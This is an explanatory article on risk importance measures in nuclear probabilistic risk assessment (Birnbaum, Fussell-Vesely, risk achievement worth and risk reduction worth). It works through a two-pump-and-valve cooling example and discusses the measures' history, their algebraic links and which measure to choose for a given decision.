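# Importance measures in probabilistic risk assessment: Fussell-Vesely, risk achievement worth and Birnbaum sensitivity

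## What a risk model contains and why its parts are ranked

Importance measures are numbers used to rank the parts of a risk model by how much each part matters to the result. Engineers use them most in nuclear power, to decide which pumps, valves and operator actions deserve money and attention. The four common measures are Birnbaum importance, Fussell-Vesely importance, risk achievement worth and risk reduction worth. Engineers calculate all four from the same kind of model, a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA).

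A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) estimates the probability or frequency of a serious failure, called the top event, from the probabilities of smaller failures. Reactor cores have been damaged too few times to give a reliable frequency, but pumps fail to start fairly often, and plants record those failures. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, describes the method by three questions in its 2013 glossary of risk terms: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences might be. Most of the definitions below come from that glossary.

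The first large model of this kind was the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which estimated accident risks at American commercial nuclear plants. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, treats it as the point where risk assessment entered reactor regulation. After a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis reported in September 1978, the NRC withdrew any past endorsement of the study's executive summary and conceded that the peer review had been inadequate. The group nonetheless thought the technique sound enough that the agency should use it more. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania restored the study's credibility because its analysts had already identified key weaknesses that led to the accident.

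The method then spread through the nuclear industry. NASA took longer to adopt it, because an early calculation had produced a probability of mission success so low that the agency avoided such work. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), the agency returned to quantitative methods after the loss of the Challenger shuttle in 1986.

### Trees, gates and cut sets

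A basic event is the smallest failure to which a risk model assigns a probability, such as an equipment failure or a human error. Analysts stop dividing a failure into parts when they have no failure records for the parts. One pump can have several basic events, because failing to start and failing to keep running are different failures with different probabilities.

A fault tree is a diagram that traces a top event back to basic events through logic gates. The output of an OR gate occurs if at least one of its inputs occurs, while the output of an AND gate occurs only if all of them do. Failures of a main item and its backup therefore go under an AND gate, because both must fail before the function is lost. The failure of anything the function cannot do without goes under an OR gate.

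An event tree runs the other way, forward from an initial disturbance to its possible outcomes. The NRC illustrates it with a parachutist. The initiating event is the jump from the airplane, and the tree branches on whether the main chute works and, if it doesn't, on whether the reserve chute works. Of the three resulting paths, two end with a safe landing and one with a casualty. Fault trees connect to the event tree at its branches. To find the probability that the reserve chute fails, for example, the analyst draws a fault tree with basic events such as a broken rip cord or a dead battery in the automatic opening device. In a reactor model, the initiating event might be a loss of power from the grid, and the tree would branch on whether the emergency generators and cooling systems work.

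Once the trees exist, the analyst reduces them to minimal cut sets. A minimal cut set is a set of basic events that together cause the top event, but would not if any one of them were removed. One of the NRC's examples has two groups of pumps, the first containing A, B and C and the second D and E. A single pump failure disables its whole group, and the plant loses pumping only if both groups fail. Of the 21 combinations of failures that would cause this, only six are minimal, each pairing one pump from the first group with one from the second. The other 15 contain at least one of these pairs plus failures that aren't needed to cause the loss.

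A minimal cut set also leaves out failures that seem relevant but are not. Suppose a plant loses grid power, all its emergency diesel generators fail, and its electrically driven cooling pumps break down. The pumps could not have run without power anyway, so the minimal cut set contains only the loss of grid power and the failure of the generators.

### Two pumps and a valve

The calculations from here on use a much smaller system. A plant has a cooling system with two pumps, A and B, either of which can supply all the water needed. The water from both pumps passes through a single valve, V. The top event is that cooling fails when the plant needs it, which happens if V fails or if A and B both fail. The fault tree has an OR gate at the top, whose inputs are the failure of V and the output of an AND gate that joins the failures of A and B.

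| Basic event | Probability | Minimal cut set it belongs to |
|---|---|---|
| Valve V fails | 0.00001 | {V} |
| Pump A fails | 0.01 | {A, B} |
| Pump B fails | 0.02 | {A, B} |

The probability of a cut set is the product of the probabilities of its members, provided the members fail independently of one another. For {V} that is 0.00001. For {A, B} it is 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002. Adding the two gives the baseline risk, the risk with every basic event at its normal value:

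0.00001 + 0.0002 = 0.00021

Cooling fails about once in every 4,800 times the plant calls for it.

That sum is slightly too high because it counts twice the occasions when V and both pumps fail. Subtracting the probability that both cut sets occur together, which is 0.00001 × 0.0002, or 0.000000002, gives the exact baseline risk of 0.000209998. The error is about one part in 100,000, far smaller than any plausible uncertainty in the failure probabilities.

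The error stays small because the failures are rare. If the two cut sets had probabilities of 0.3 and 0.4, the sum would be 0.7 and the true figure 0.58, and with larger inputs the sum could exceed 1, which is impossible for a probability. The sum never underestimates the true figure, which is useful in safety work. Fussell's *How to Hand-Calculate System Reliability and Safety Characteristics* (1975) offered a simple method that likewise "would always overpredict (usually very slightly)" how badly a system performs. Analysts use software for models too large to calculate by hand. Idaho National Laboratory's manual for one such program, SAPHIRE, describes the same steps from fault tree to minimal cut sets to the probability of the top event.

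The assumption of independence is more questionable than the addition. Two pumps of the same make, in the same room and maintained by the same crew, can fail for the same reason on the same day. This is a common-cause failure, in which several components fail at once from one shared cause. The NRC gives the example of two emergency diesel generators that won't start because their fuel oil is bad. The components need not fail in the same way. Faulty bearings might keep one generator from starting and stop the other after it has begun to run, which is still a common-cause failure because the cause is shared.

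Analysts usually handle this by adding a basic event for the shared failure. In the cooling system, this event would disable both pumps, forming a cut set with one member. If its probability were 0.001, a tenth of pump A's, the baseline risk would rise from 0.00021 to about 0.00121, nearly six times as high. A model without common-cause failures can therefore make backup equipment seem far more reliable than it is. The two-pump example omits them to keep the arithmetic short.

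### Core damage and large early release

The figure of 0.00021 is the probability that cooling fails each time it is needed. Reactor PRAs usually report frequencies, which are rates over time. Multiplying the probability by how often cooling is needed gives the frequency of failure. If cooling were needed once in ten years on average, it would fail at a rate of 0.1 × 0.00021, or 0.000021 per year.

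American reactor regulation relies mainly on two frequencies. The first, core damage frequency (CDF), is the estimated number of core damage accidents per reactor-year. Analysts calculate it by adding the frequencies of all the accident sequences that end in core damage. The NRC uses "core damage" to mean the onset of damage, with or without melted fuel, that could lead to a release of radioactive material large enough to affect public health if nobody stops it.

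Large early release frequency (LERF) is the estimated number of accidents per reactor-year that release a large amount of radioactivity before off-site emergency measures can protect people. In such an accident, the core is damaged and the containment, the steel or reinforced concrete structure around the reactor, fails or leaves a path open to the outside.

An importance measure always refers to one particular top event, so any ranking depends on which of the two frequencies is used. A valve that seals a pipe through the containment wall may do little to prevent core damage, and so rank low by CDF, but have a large effect on LERF.

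### What a total leaves out

A manager who learns that cooling fails once in about 4,800 demands can judge whether the system is good enough, if there is a standard to compare it with, but cannot tell from that figure what to do next. The same total could come from one bad valve, a pair of bad pumps, or a hundred small weaknesses that no single repair would fix. In a 1994 review of how its own staff used PRA, the NRC gave a similar warning about an even coarser total, the sum of frequency times consequence over all accident scenarios. That sum is simple to communicate but can mislead, because a frequent minor accident and a rare disastrous one may contribute equally to it.

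An analyst can test a proposed change by altering the model and calculating a new total, and for many decisions that is the right method. It fails when nobody can say how the change would alter the inputs. *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments*, a 2000 letter from the NRC's advisory committee, gives the example of deciding how much special treatment, beyond ordinary commercial practice, a plant must give a piece of equipment. Nobody calculates the effect of those requirements on CDF or LERF. Instead, plants sort the equipment by importance, and the requirements are then decided for each category.

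Ranking is a substitute for a calculation that is often unavailable, but it needs a definition of "important". In the two-pump system, valve V could be the least important part or the most important, depending on the definition. V almost never fails, and the two pumps fail together twenty times as often as it does. A manager who wants fewer cooling failures should therefore look at the pumps first, since a better valve would hardly change the total. But if V fails, no water arrives even when both pumps are working, whereas one pump can carry on if the other breaks. A manager who ranked V last and cut back its inspections for that reason would be neglecting the one component that has no backup.

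Z. W. Birnbaum, a mathematician at the University of Washington, had worked on a similar system in the late 1960s, with one component in series with a group of others that back one another up. Intuitively, the single component matters more than any member of the group. Birnbaum wanted a quantity that would agree with that intuition and extend to systems too complicated to judge intuitively, and he published one in 1969. He also wanted to know which component to improve to get the most system reliability for the money.

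Fussell was a nuclear engineer at the University of Tennessee whose 1975 method let engineers calculate component importance, among other things, by hand. Fussell-Vesely importance is named after him and William Vesely.

Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983) addressed the puzzle of the valve most directly in *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*, a report for the NRC. They set out to evaluate the importance of the containment and of the various safety functions in existing risk assessments, and they distinguished two senses of importance. A feature can be important because improving it would reduce the risk further, or because the present level of risk depends on its continuing to work. Risk reduction worth measures the first and helps to choose which features to improve, while risk achievement worth measures the second and helps to choose which ones to protect through maintenance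 and reliability programs. Vesely and Davis (1985) presented both measures in a journal article, *Two Measures of Risk Importance and Their Application*, and applied the idea to human actions as well as design features. A manager can therefore rank V low for improvement and high for protection without contradiction.

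## Calculating the four measures

A manager needs one number to rank valve V low for improvement and another to rank it high for protection. The four measures provide these numbers by comparing the baseline risk with the risk if one component were certain to fail, or certain to work. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Development of a Burden Importance Measure for Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assessment*, still treat the four as the conventional set in nuclear work. The NRC's advisory committee wrote in 2000 that analysts commonly used Fussell-Vesely importance and risk achievement worth, and occasionally used Birnbaum importance. This section starts with Birnbaum importance because the other three follow from it with a little algebra.

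### The risk at both extremes

Let p be the failure probability of one component and R the baseline risk. The formulas also use R(failed), the risk if that component has failed, and R(working), the risk if it is working. An analyst recalculates the risk with p set to 1 to get R(failed) and with p set to 0 to get R(working), keeping every other probability unchanged.

If pump A has failed, the plant loses cooling when either B or V fails, which has a probability of 0.02 + 0.00001 = 0.02001. If A is certain to work, only a failure of valve V can cause loss of cooling, so the risk is 0.00001. The calculation for B is the same, with A's failure probability in place of B's. If V has failed, the plant is certain to lose cooling, so the risk is 1. If V is certain to work, the plant loses cooling only when both pumps fail, so the risk is 0.0002.

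| Component | p | R(working) | R | R(failed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valve V | 0.00001 | 0.0002 | 0.00021 | 1 |
| Pump A | 0.01 | 0.00001 | 0.00021 | 0.02001 |
| Pump B | 0.02 | 0.00001 | 0.00021 | 0.01001 |

The baseline risk is an average of the two extremes, weighted by how often the component fails and how often it works:

R = p × R(failed) + (1 − p) × R(working)

For pump A this gives 0.01 × 0.02001 + 0.99 × 0.00001 = 0.00021, which matches the baseline risk. On a graph of risk against p, the equation is a straight line from R(working) at p = 0 to R(failed) at p = 1. The line's height at the component's actual failure probability is the baseline risk. Birnbaum importance, RAW and RRW all compare heights on this line, and FV very nearly does too.

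### Birnbaum importance

Birnbaum importance = R(failed) − R(working)

Birnbaum importance is the risk at p = 1 minus the risk at p = 0, where p is the component's failure probability. Because risk is a straight line in p, this difference is also the line's slope, the rate at which risk changes as p changes. The Birnbaum importance is 1 − 0.0002 = 0.9998, or about 1, for the valve, 0.02001 − 0.00001 = 0.02 for pump A, and 0.01001 − 0.00001 = 0.01 for pump B.

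A slope of 0.02 means that if A's failure probability rises by 0.001, the risk rises by 0.00002. The same increase in V's failure probability would add 0.001 to the risk, nearly five times the present total.

Rausand's *Component Importance* gives a third interpretation of Birnbaum importance, alongside the slope and the difference. It is the probability that the component is critical, meaning that the other components are in a state where the system works if this one works and fails if this one fails. The valve is critical unless both pumps are down, so its importance is 1 − 0.0002 = 0.9998. Pump A is critical only when B is down and the valve is sound. This has probability 0.02 × 0.99999, or about 0.02, so a pump's Birnbaum importance is approximately its partner's failure probability.

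Pump A, the more reliable of the two, therefore has the higher importance. Rausand shows that the most reliable component always has the highest Birnbaum importance among components that back one another up, while the least reliable has it where the system needs every component. His conclusion that an engineer should improve the more reliable member of a parallel pair holds for equal absolute cuts in failure probability. Taking 0.001 off A's failure probability lowers the risk by 0.00002, and taking 0.001 off B's lowers it by half as much. But 0.001 is a tenth of A's failure probability and a twentieth of B's. Cutting either pump's failure probability by a tenth would lower the risk by the same amount.

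A component's Birnbaum importance does not depend on its own failure probability. If valve V failed once in every ten demands instead of once in 100,000, the system would be far less reliable, but V's Birnbaum importance would still be 0.9998. Haugen and Rausand remark in *Importance of Basic Events* that this may be a weakness. But it also means that an analyst with only a rough estimate of a component's failure probability can still calculate the component's importance and see whether better data would be worth collecting.

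Birnbaum importance also follows a chain rule, which saves work when a system contains subsystems. If a subsystem fails independently of everything outside it, a component's importance to the whole system is its importance within the subsystem multiplied by the subsystem's importance to the whole system. The two pumps form a subsystem whose importance to the cooling system is about 1, because losing both stops the water. Pump A's importance within the pair is 0.02, so its importance to the cooling system is again about 0.02.

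Sometimes an engineer can change a failure rate per hour but not p directly. The sensitivity to that failure rate is the Birnbaum importance multiplied by the derivative of p with respect to the failure rate. If several components share one failure rate, the total sensitivity to it is the sum of their individual sensitivities.

Birnbaum importance is a difference between two risks, so it has the same units as the risk. If the plant needs cooling once in ten years, the valve's Birnbaum importance for the frequency of cooling failure is about 0.1 per year. The other measures are ratios, so they have no units and would not change. The initiating event, the demand for cooling, is a frequency and can exceed 1, so an analyst can't compare its slope directly with a pump's.

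### Fussell-Vesely importance

FV = (probability of the minimal cut sets that contain the component) ÷ R

FV is the share of the baseline risk that comes from cut sets containing the component. The analyst adds the probabilities of those cut sets and divides by the baseline risk. The valve's only cut set is {V}, so its FV is 0.00001 ÷ 0.00021 = 0.048. Both pumps belong to {A, B}, so each has an FV of 0.0002 ÷ 0.00021 = 0.952.

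The two pumps have the same FV even though B fails twice as often as A, because neither can cause a loss of cooling without the other. The three values add up to 1.952 because the cut set {A, B} counts once for each pump. FV therefore does not divide the risk among components, and adding the pumps' values together would attribute 190 percent of the risk to them.

FV also gives the largest reduction in risk that improving a component can achieve. A perfect valve would eliminate {V} and leave everything else unchanged, so improving the valve can reduce risk by at most 4.8 percent.

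### Risk achievement worth

RAW = R(failed) ÷ R

RAW is the factor by which risk would rise if the component were certain to fail. The analyst sets p to 1, recalculates the risk and divides by the baseline. For the valve, the result is 1 ÷ 0.00021, about 4,762. For pump A it is 0.02001 ÷ 0.00021, about 95, and for pump B 0.01001 ÷ 0.00021, about 48. A RAW of 1 means that the component's failure would not change the risk.

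The valve's RAW of 4,762 is the highest possible in this system, because no risk can exceed 1. Any component whose failure alone would stop the cooling would have the same RAW, however reliable it was.

The ratio also depends on its denominator, and therefore on parts of the system unrelated to the component. Laitonen and Niemelä, in *Analyzing system changes with importance measure pairs*, demonstrate this with a pipe, a valve and a pump in a single line, whose failure probabilities are 0.00001, 0.0001 and 0.01. Any one failure stops the flow, so all three have a RAW of 98.9. They then add a second pump and valve in parallel, which reduces the system's failure probability from 0.0101 to 0.0000211. The pipe is no more dangerous than before, and its Birnbaum importance is still 1, but its RAW rises to about 47,400 and its FV from about 0.001 to 0.474, because the total risk is now much smaller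 and the pipe accounts for more of it.

Some publications use other versions of RAW. In *Importance Measures from Complex Reliability Simulations*, Borgonovo and Smith (2025) give a version that subtracts the baseline from R(failed) instead of dividing by it, and trace it to Vesely and colleagues. Rausand mentions another that divides and then subtracts 1 to express only the increase. For pump A, the ratio is 95.3, the difference is 0.0198, and the ratio minus 1 is 94.3. A reader comparing two studies has to check which version each one uses.

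The same calculation works for outcomes other than a yes-or-no failure. Kim and Lee point out that two accidents can both avoid core damage while one comes much closer to it. They replace the probability of core damage with a burden that grows exponentially as the lowest water level in the core falls, and grows at a faster rate once the level reaches 20 percent, where they assume damage occurs. They multiply the burden of each simulated accident by the accident's probability and add the results. RAW is then the total when a component is assumed to have failed, divided by the ordinary total. The analyst chooses the growth rates, so the ranking depends partly on a judgment about how bad a near miss is.

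### Risk reduction worth

RRW = R ÷ R(working)

RRW is the factor by which risk would fall if the component never failed. The steps are the same as for RAW, except that p becomes 0 and the baseline risk is divided by the new risk. The valve's RRW is 0.00021 ÷ 0.0002 = 1.05. If either pump never failed, only the valve's risk would remain, so the RRW of each pump is 0.00021 ÷ 0.00001 = 21.

If the system had no valve, one perfect pump would reduce the risk to zero, and calculating RRW would require dividing by zero. Rausand therefore marks RRW as undefined for components in a purely parallel system. A very large RRW usually means that little else in the model can cause the top event. Pump A's RRW of 21 is the present risk divided by the tiny risk from the valve.

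RRW is an upper limit because no real pump is perfectly reliable. Rausand describes a more realistic calculation that replaces p with the best value available for that type of component, rather than 0. If the best pump on the market failed once in 200 demands, installing it as A would lower the risk to 0.00001 + 0.005 × 0.02 = 0.00011. The risk would fall by a factor of 1.9, compared with 21 for a perfect pump.

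### Why the valve comes first and last

| Component | Birnbaum | FV | RAW | RRW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valve V | 1.00 | 0.048 | 4,762 | 1.05 |
| Pump A | 0.02 | 0.952 | 95 | 21 |
| Pump B | 0.01 | 0.952 | 48 | 21 |

The valve ranks first by Birnbaum importance and RAW and last by FV and RRW. The straight line explains why. The baseline risk lies somewhere between the two ends, and it divides Birnbaum importance into two parts:

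Birnbaum importance = [R(failed) − R] + [R − R(working)]

The first bracketed term is the increase in risk if the component were certain to fail. The second is the decrease in risk if the component never failed. RAW depends on the first term and RRW on the second, but both measures are ratios.

For the valve, the rise would be 0.99979 and the fall 0.00001. Its failure probability is already close to zero, so the baseline lies very near the bottom of a steep line. For pump A, the rise would be 0.0198 and the fall 0.0002. Its line is one-fiftieth as steep, but the pump fails a thousand times as often as the valve, so the baseline lies further along the line and the possible fall is twenty times as large.

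Very reliable components with no backup tend to follow the valve's pattern, and unreliable components with a backup tend to follow the pumps' pattern. Engineers usually design systems this way on purpose, paying for high reliability where they cannot install a spare.

### How the measures are linked

Only three inputs are needed for any component: p, R and its Birnbaum importance. The other measures follow from them. Start with the minimal cut sets, as Laitonen and Niemelä do. Each cut set either contains the component or does not, and each one that does has p as a factor exactly once. The baseline risk is therefore

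R = a × p + b

where b is the total probability of the cut sets without the component, and a is what remains of the others after taking out the factor p. For pump A, a is 0.02 and b is 0.00001.

Setting p to 1 gives a + b and setting it to 0 gives b. The difference is a, so a is the Birnbaum importance. The cut sets containing the component have a total probability of a × p, and dividing that by R gives the first link:

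FV = Birnbaum importance × p ÷ R

For RAW, moving p from its actual value up to 1 raises the risk by a × (1 − p), so R(failed) is R + a × (1 − p). Dividing by R gives 1 + a × (1 − p) ÷ R. By the first link, a ÷ R is the same as FV ÷ p, and therefore

RAW = 1 + FV × (1 − p) ÷ p

For RRW, R(working) is what remains after removing the component's share of the risk, which is R × (1 − FV). Dividing R by that gives

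RRW = 1 ÷ (1 − FV)

For pump A, the formulas give an FV of 0.02 × 0.01 ÷ 0.00021 = 0.9524, which matches the share of the cut set {A, B}. They give a RAW of 1 + 0.9524 × 0.99 ÷ 0.01 = 95.3 and an RRW of 1 ÷ 0.0476 = 21, both of which match the direct calculations. Rounding FV to 0.952 before calculating RRW gives 20.8 instead, because a small relative error in FV becomes a large one in 1 − FV when FV is close to 1.

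RRW depends only on FV and rises with it, so the two always rank components in the same order, and reporting both adds no information about the ranking. RAW and Birnbaum importance usually give the same ranking too. They differ if the system needs every component to work, because RAW is then the same for all components, while Birnbaum importance is higher for the less reliable ones.

For a component with a known p, FV determines RAW. A component that fails once in 10,000 demands and has an FV of 0.01 must have a RAW of about 101, whatever system it belongs to. Laitonen and Niemelä note that earlier papers, one of them by Vesely, denied that any functional relation existed between the two measures. Across a whole plant, no single curve converts one into the other, since two components with the same FV can have very different RAWs. If the valve and pumps had equal FVs, for example, their RAWs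 would differ greatly because their failure probabilities do.

### When the links hold

The derivation assumes that components fail independently. Without that assumption, "the risk with the pump certainly failed" could mean two things. Suppose the model also includes a common-cause failure of both pumps, again with a probability of 0.001. If maintenance staff switch A off, the probability that B is unavailable is about 0.021, its own 0.02 plus the shared cause. If A instead fails on demand and nobody yet knows why, B is more likely to be down too. The probability that A fails is now about 0.011, and the probability that both pumps fail is about 0.0012, mostly through the shared cause. Dividing the second by the first gives a probability of about 0.11 that B is also down, about five times as high as when staff switched A off.

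In *On the Relation of Various Reliability Measures to Each Other*, a Sandia National Laboratories report for the NRC, Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Strip (1981) examined this difference formally. One version of Birnbaum importance is the change in the probability of system failure when the component is switched between working and failed and everything else stays the same. The other compares how often the system fails when the component happens to have failed with how often it fails when the component happens to be working. They proved that the two versions agree for every possible system only if failures are independent. This matters when importance is estimated from operating records or simulation runs. Borgonovo and Smith, for example, sort simulation runs by whether a component failed, which is valid in their test case because its components fail independently.

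The measures also assume that the system is coherent, meaning that a component failure never helps. Most safety models meet this condition, but not all do. For example, suppose a tank overflows if its drain is blocked while its inlet pump is running. A failure of the pump prevents the overflow, so the pump's Birnbaum importance is negative and its RAW is zero, even though the tank cannot overflow unless the pump works. Risk plotted against the pump's failure probability is still a straight line, now sloping downward, and the algebra relating the extreme risks still holds. However, it no longer makes sense to treat Birnbaum importance as a probability or FV as a share of risk. Andrews and Beeson (2003), in *Birnbaum's Measure of Component Importance for Noncoherent Systems*, wrote that all the existing measures were strictly for coherent systems and proposed an extension of Birnbaum's.

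Summing the cut sets is a smaller approximation. In the two-pump system, setting V to 1 gives a sum of 1.0002, which is impossible for a probability. The sum exceeds 1 because it still includes {A, B}, even though the valve's failure alone already fails the system. The resulting RAW is 4,763 instead of 4,762. The difference is harmless here but can matter in large models.

### Two quantities called Fussell-Vesely

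Analysts use the name "Fussell-Vesely" for two slightly different quantities. One is the cut-set share defined above. The other is the proportion by which risk would fall if the component became perfect:

Fractional contribution = [R − R(working)] ÷ R

This quantity is also called criticality importance. By the equation of the straight line, it equals Birnbaum importance × p ÷ R exactly, without approximating the risk by a sum of cut sets. Rausand interprets it as the probability that the component caused the failure, given that the system has failed. More precisely, it is the probability in that case that the component has failed and repairing it alone would restore the system.

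The two quantities are identical when the analyst simply adds up the cut set probabilities. They differ when the analyst calculates probabilities exactly and cut sets can occur together. *Importance Assessment in PSA with Advanced Calculation Approaches* (Bäckström, Krcal and Wang, 2024) illustrates this with a system of three components, A, B and C, that fails when any two fail. Its minimal cut sets are {A, B}, {B, C} and {A, C}.

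Suppose each component fails with probability 0.1. The probability that all three fail is 0.001, and the probability that exactly two fail is 0.027, or 0.009 for each pair, so the system's failure probability is 0.028. A cut set containing A has occurred if only A and B have failed, only A and C have failed, or all three have failed. The total probability of these cases is 0.019, so the cut-set share is 0.019 ÷ 0.028 = 0.679. But if all three have failed, repairing A does not restore the system, because B and C are still down. The fractional contribution excludes that case, so it is 0.018 ÷ 0.028 = 0.643.

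| Failure probability of each component | Cut-set share | Fractional contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.668 | 0.664 |
| 0.1 | 0.679 | 0.643 |
| 0.5 | 0.750 | 0.500 |

The gap between Fussell's measure and the repair-based one is negligible when failures are rare, the setting Fussell had in mind. Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Strip found the two virtually identical in that setting, because two cut sets almost never occur at once. In the two-pump system, they differ by about one part in 100,000 of the baseline risk. Some models, such as those for earthquakes, include high probabilities, and in these models the choice of measure can change the results noticeably.

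Bäckström and colleagues recommend the fractional contribution for ranking components. They work for RiskSpectrum, a company whose software can calculate it exactly, but their argument relies only on arithmetic. The fractional contribution is the proportion by which risk rises if the component's failure probability doubles, and also the proportion by which risk falls if that probability goes to zero. In the three-component system, doubling A's failure probability from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the risk from 0.028 to 0.046, an increase of 64.3 percent. The cut-set share, at 67.9 percent, is higher than both changes. Its advantage is convenience, since an analyst can calculate it from a list of cut sets without solving the model again. In what follows, FV means the cut-set share.

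Borgonovo and Smith define FV in a third way, as the probability that the component has failed, given that the system has. That probability equals p × RAW. For pump A it is 0.953, close to the values from the other two definitions, but this definition also gives nonzero scores to components that have no effect on the system. Suppose a light bulb in the pump room is broken half the time. It will also be broken in half of all cooling failures, so it would score 0.5, although its cut-set share and its fractional contribution are both zero.

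The definition is less likely to mislead in Borgonovo and Smith's own example, which has two parallel lines, each with one pump and one valve. The probability of failure over 24 hours is 0.069 for a pump and 0.047 for a valve. Losing either part disables its line, so all four parts have the same RAW, 8.84. The FV is 0.61 for each pump and 0.41 for each valve. The cut-set share gives the same values here because, whenever the system is down, every failed part belongs to a cut set that has occurred. The fractional contributions are lower, about 0.59 for a pump and 0.39 for a valve, because repairing a pump would not help if the valve in the same line were also broken.

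### Importance without probabilities

Early in a design, engineers may know how the parts fit together but not how often each one fails. For this situation, Birnbaum proposed structural importance, the share of all possible states of the other components in which a given component is critical. Setting every failure probability to one half in the Birnbaum measure gives the same result, because every combination of working and failed components is then equally likely.

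In the two-pump system, the pumps have four possible combined states: both working, only A failed, only B failed, or both failed. The valve, V, is critical in all but the last, so its structural importance is 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75. B and V also have four possible combined states, and pump A is critical only when B has failed and V is working. A's structural importance is therefore 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25, and B's is the same.

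The valve still ranks first, but its structural importance is only three times a pump's, compared with fifty times pump A's at the actual failure probabilities. The structural calculation gives a double pump failure a probability of one quarter, which greatly understates the pair's reliability. Karanta, in *Importance measures for the dynamic flowgraph methodology*, considers the main merit of structural measures to be that they need no probabilities, but also judges measures that assume equal probabilities to be uninformative. Both points are fair, because structural importance can identify a component without a backup from a drawing but is a poor guide once data exist.

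The same arithmetic had appeared earlier in the study of voting. Suppose a committee member V has two votes, A and B have one each, and a motion needs two votes to pass. The motion passes if V votes for it or if both A and B do, just as the cooling stops if the valve fails or if both pumps fail. In 1965 the lawyer John Banzhaf proposed measuring a voter's power by counting the situations in which changing that voter's decision would change the result. For this committee, his measure is 0.75 for V and 0.25 each for A and B. Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Strip showed that Banzhaf's value equals Birnbaum's importance when all probabilities are one half, a connection they believed nobody had noticed before.

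They found a second match between the two fields. In 1975 Richard Barlow and Frank Proschan defined a component's importance as the probability that its failure is the one that brings the system down. If components fail in a random order, with every order equally likely and no repairs, this probability equals a value that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley had derived in 1953 for players in a game. The three components of the cooling system can fail in six orders. The valve's failure ends the cooling in the four orders where the valve does not fail last. Pump A's failure does so only in the order B, A, V, and pump B's only in the order A, B, V. The values are therefore 2/3 for the valve and 1/6 for each pump. Unlike Birnbaum's structural figures, they add up to 1, because exactly one failure brings the system down in each order.

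This match no longer holds when components are repaired, even if they all fail and recover at the same rates. Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Strip considered a system that fails when component 3 and at least one of components 1 and 2 have failed. Without repairs, component 3 would cause two thirds of the system's failures. With repairs, it causes half of them if each component is rarely out of service, and components 1 and 2 cause a quarter each. If each component is out of service nearly all the time, component 3 causes almost all of the system's failures.

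## Choosing a measure for the decision at hand

The valve ranks first by two of the measures and last by the other two, so an analyst can't tell a manager which component is most important without first choosing a measure. Each measure gives the effect of one particular change, such as losing a component or making it perfect. The best measure for a decision is the one whose change most resembles what the manager plans to do.

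### Three choices, three rankings

Suppose the manager can afford to halve one failure probability. Halving pump A's, from 0.01 to 0.005, lowers the risk from 0.00021 to 0.00011, a saving of 0.0001. Halving pump B's saves the same amount. Halving the valve's saves 0.000005, a twentieth as much. FV puts the components in this order because cutting a failure probability by some fraction removes the same fraction of the component's share of the risk:

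Risk removed = fractional cut × FV × R

For pump A this is 0.5 × 0.952 × 0.00021 = 0.0001. RRW ranks components in the same order, so either measure can be used to choose what to improve, as long as similar proportional improvements are available for every component. This is sometimes true. For example, testing standby equipment twice as often roughly halves the chance that it has a hidden fault when the plant needs it, whatever that chance was before.

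Other changes alter failure probability by the same absolute amount at any component. Suppose maintenance crews have a 0.00001 chance of leaving any given component disabled after working on it, and the manager can pay for a second check that eliminates this error at one component. The check reduces risk by 0.00001 at the valve, 0.0000002 at pump A and 0.0000001 at pump B. Birnbaum importance ranks the components in this order because it measures the risk removed per unit of failure probability. The reduction at the valve is 50 times that at pump A, but it uses up the valve's entire failure probability, so spending more there would achieve nothing. The same check lowers pump A's failure probability only from 0.01 to 0.00999. Birnbaum importance gives the value of a reduction of a given size but doesn't show whether that reduction is possible.

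The third choice is which component a crew may take out of service for repair while the plant keeps running. This is the case RAW describes. The ratio also gives a limit on the length of the repair, if the demand for cooling is equally likely on any day:

Added risk, in years of normal risk = (RAW − 1) × days out of service ÷ 365

Ten days without pump A add as much risk as 2.6 ordinary years of operation, and ten days without pump B as much as 1.3. If the manager wants no single repair to add more than a tenth of a year's normal risk, the crew has about nine hours for pump A, nineteen for pump B and eleven minutes for the valve. In practice, the valve repair has to wait until the plant is in a state that does not need the cooling.

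| Change to one component | Valve V | Pump A | Pump B | Measure with the same ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve its failure probability | −0.000005 | −0.0001 | −0.0001 | FV, RRW |
| Cut its failure probability by 0.00001 | −0.00001 | −0.0000002 | −0.0000001 | Birnbaum |
| Take it out of service | +0.99979 | +0.0198 | +0.0098 | RAW |

RAW is also usually used to identify the components a plant must keep reliable, but it needs more care here because it assumes a component has failed, whereas neglect only makes failure more likely. If a cut in inspections doubled every failure probability, the valve's deterioration alone would add 0.00001 to the risk and either pump's alone would add 0.0002, which is the same ranking as FV gives. The reason to watch the valve closely is that its failure probability could rise by a much larger factor. At 0.001 it would still be a tenth of pump A's, and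 few people would notice anything wrong with the valve, but the risk would have risen nearly sixfold, to 0.0012.

Vrbanić, Basić and Samanta (2018) state in *Basic Relation between RAW and RRW and Some of Its Implications* that a component's RAW cannot exceed 1 divided by its failure probability. This limit is 100 for pump A and 50 for pump B, and their actual RAWs, 95 and 48, are close to it. A very high RAW is therefore a concern only for components that the model treats as very reliable, because the baseline risk already includes much of the harm that an unreliable component can do.

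That makes RAW a good guide to which assumptions to check. The NRC's *Introduction to Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a training manual for plant inspectors, recommends RAW for finding the equipment whose reliability most needs verifying. Inspectors learn more about the plant's safety from finding that the valve has failed twice in a thousand tests than from finding the same of a pump.

### What the reactor studies showed

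In 1983, Vesely and colleagues proposed using risk reduction worth for improvement and risk achievement worth for protection. Vesely and Davis tested whether the two measures gave similar rankings in a group of reactor risk assessments that the NRC had commissioned to extend the methods of the *Reactor Safety Study* to other plants. The worths varied by orders of magnitude within a plant and from one plant to another. The systems, components and human actions that mattered most for reducing risk were not necessarily the ones that mattered most for keeping it at its present level. Vesely and Davis concluded that every PRA should include both calculations, and they plotted the results for managers. The NRC's training manual includes a similar chart of both worths for the safety systems at Sequoyah, a plant in Tennessee.

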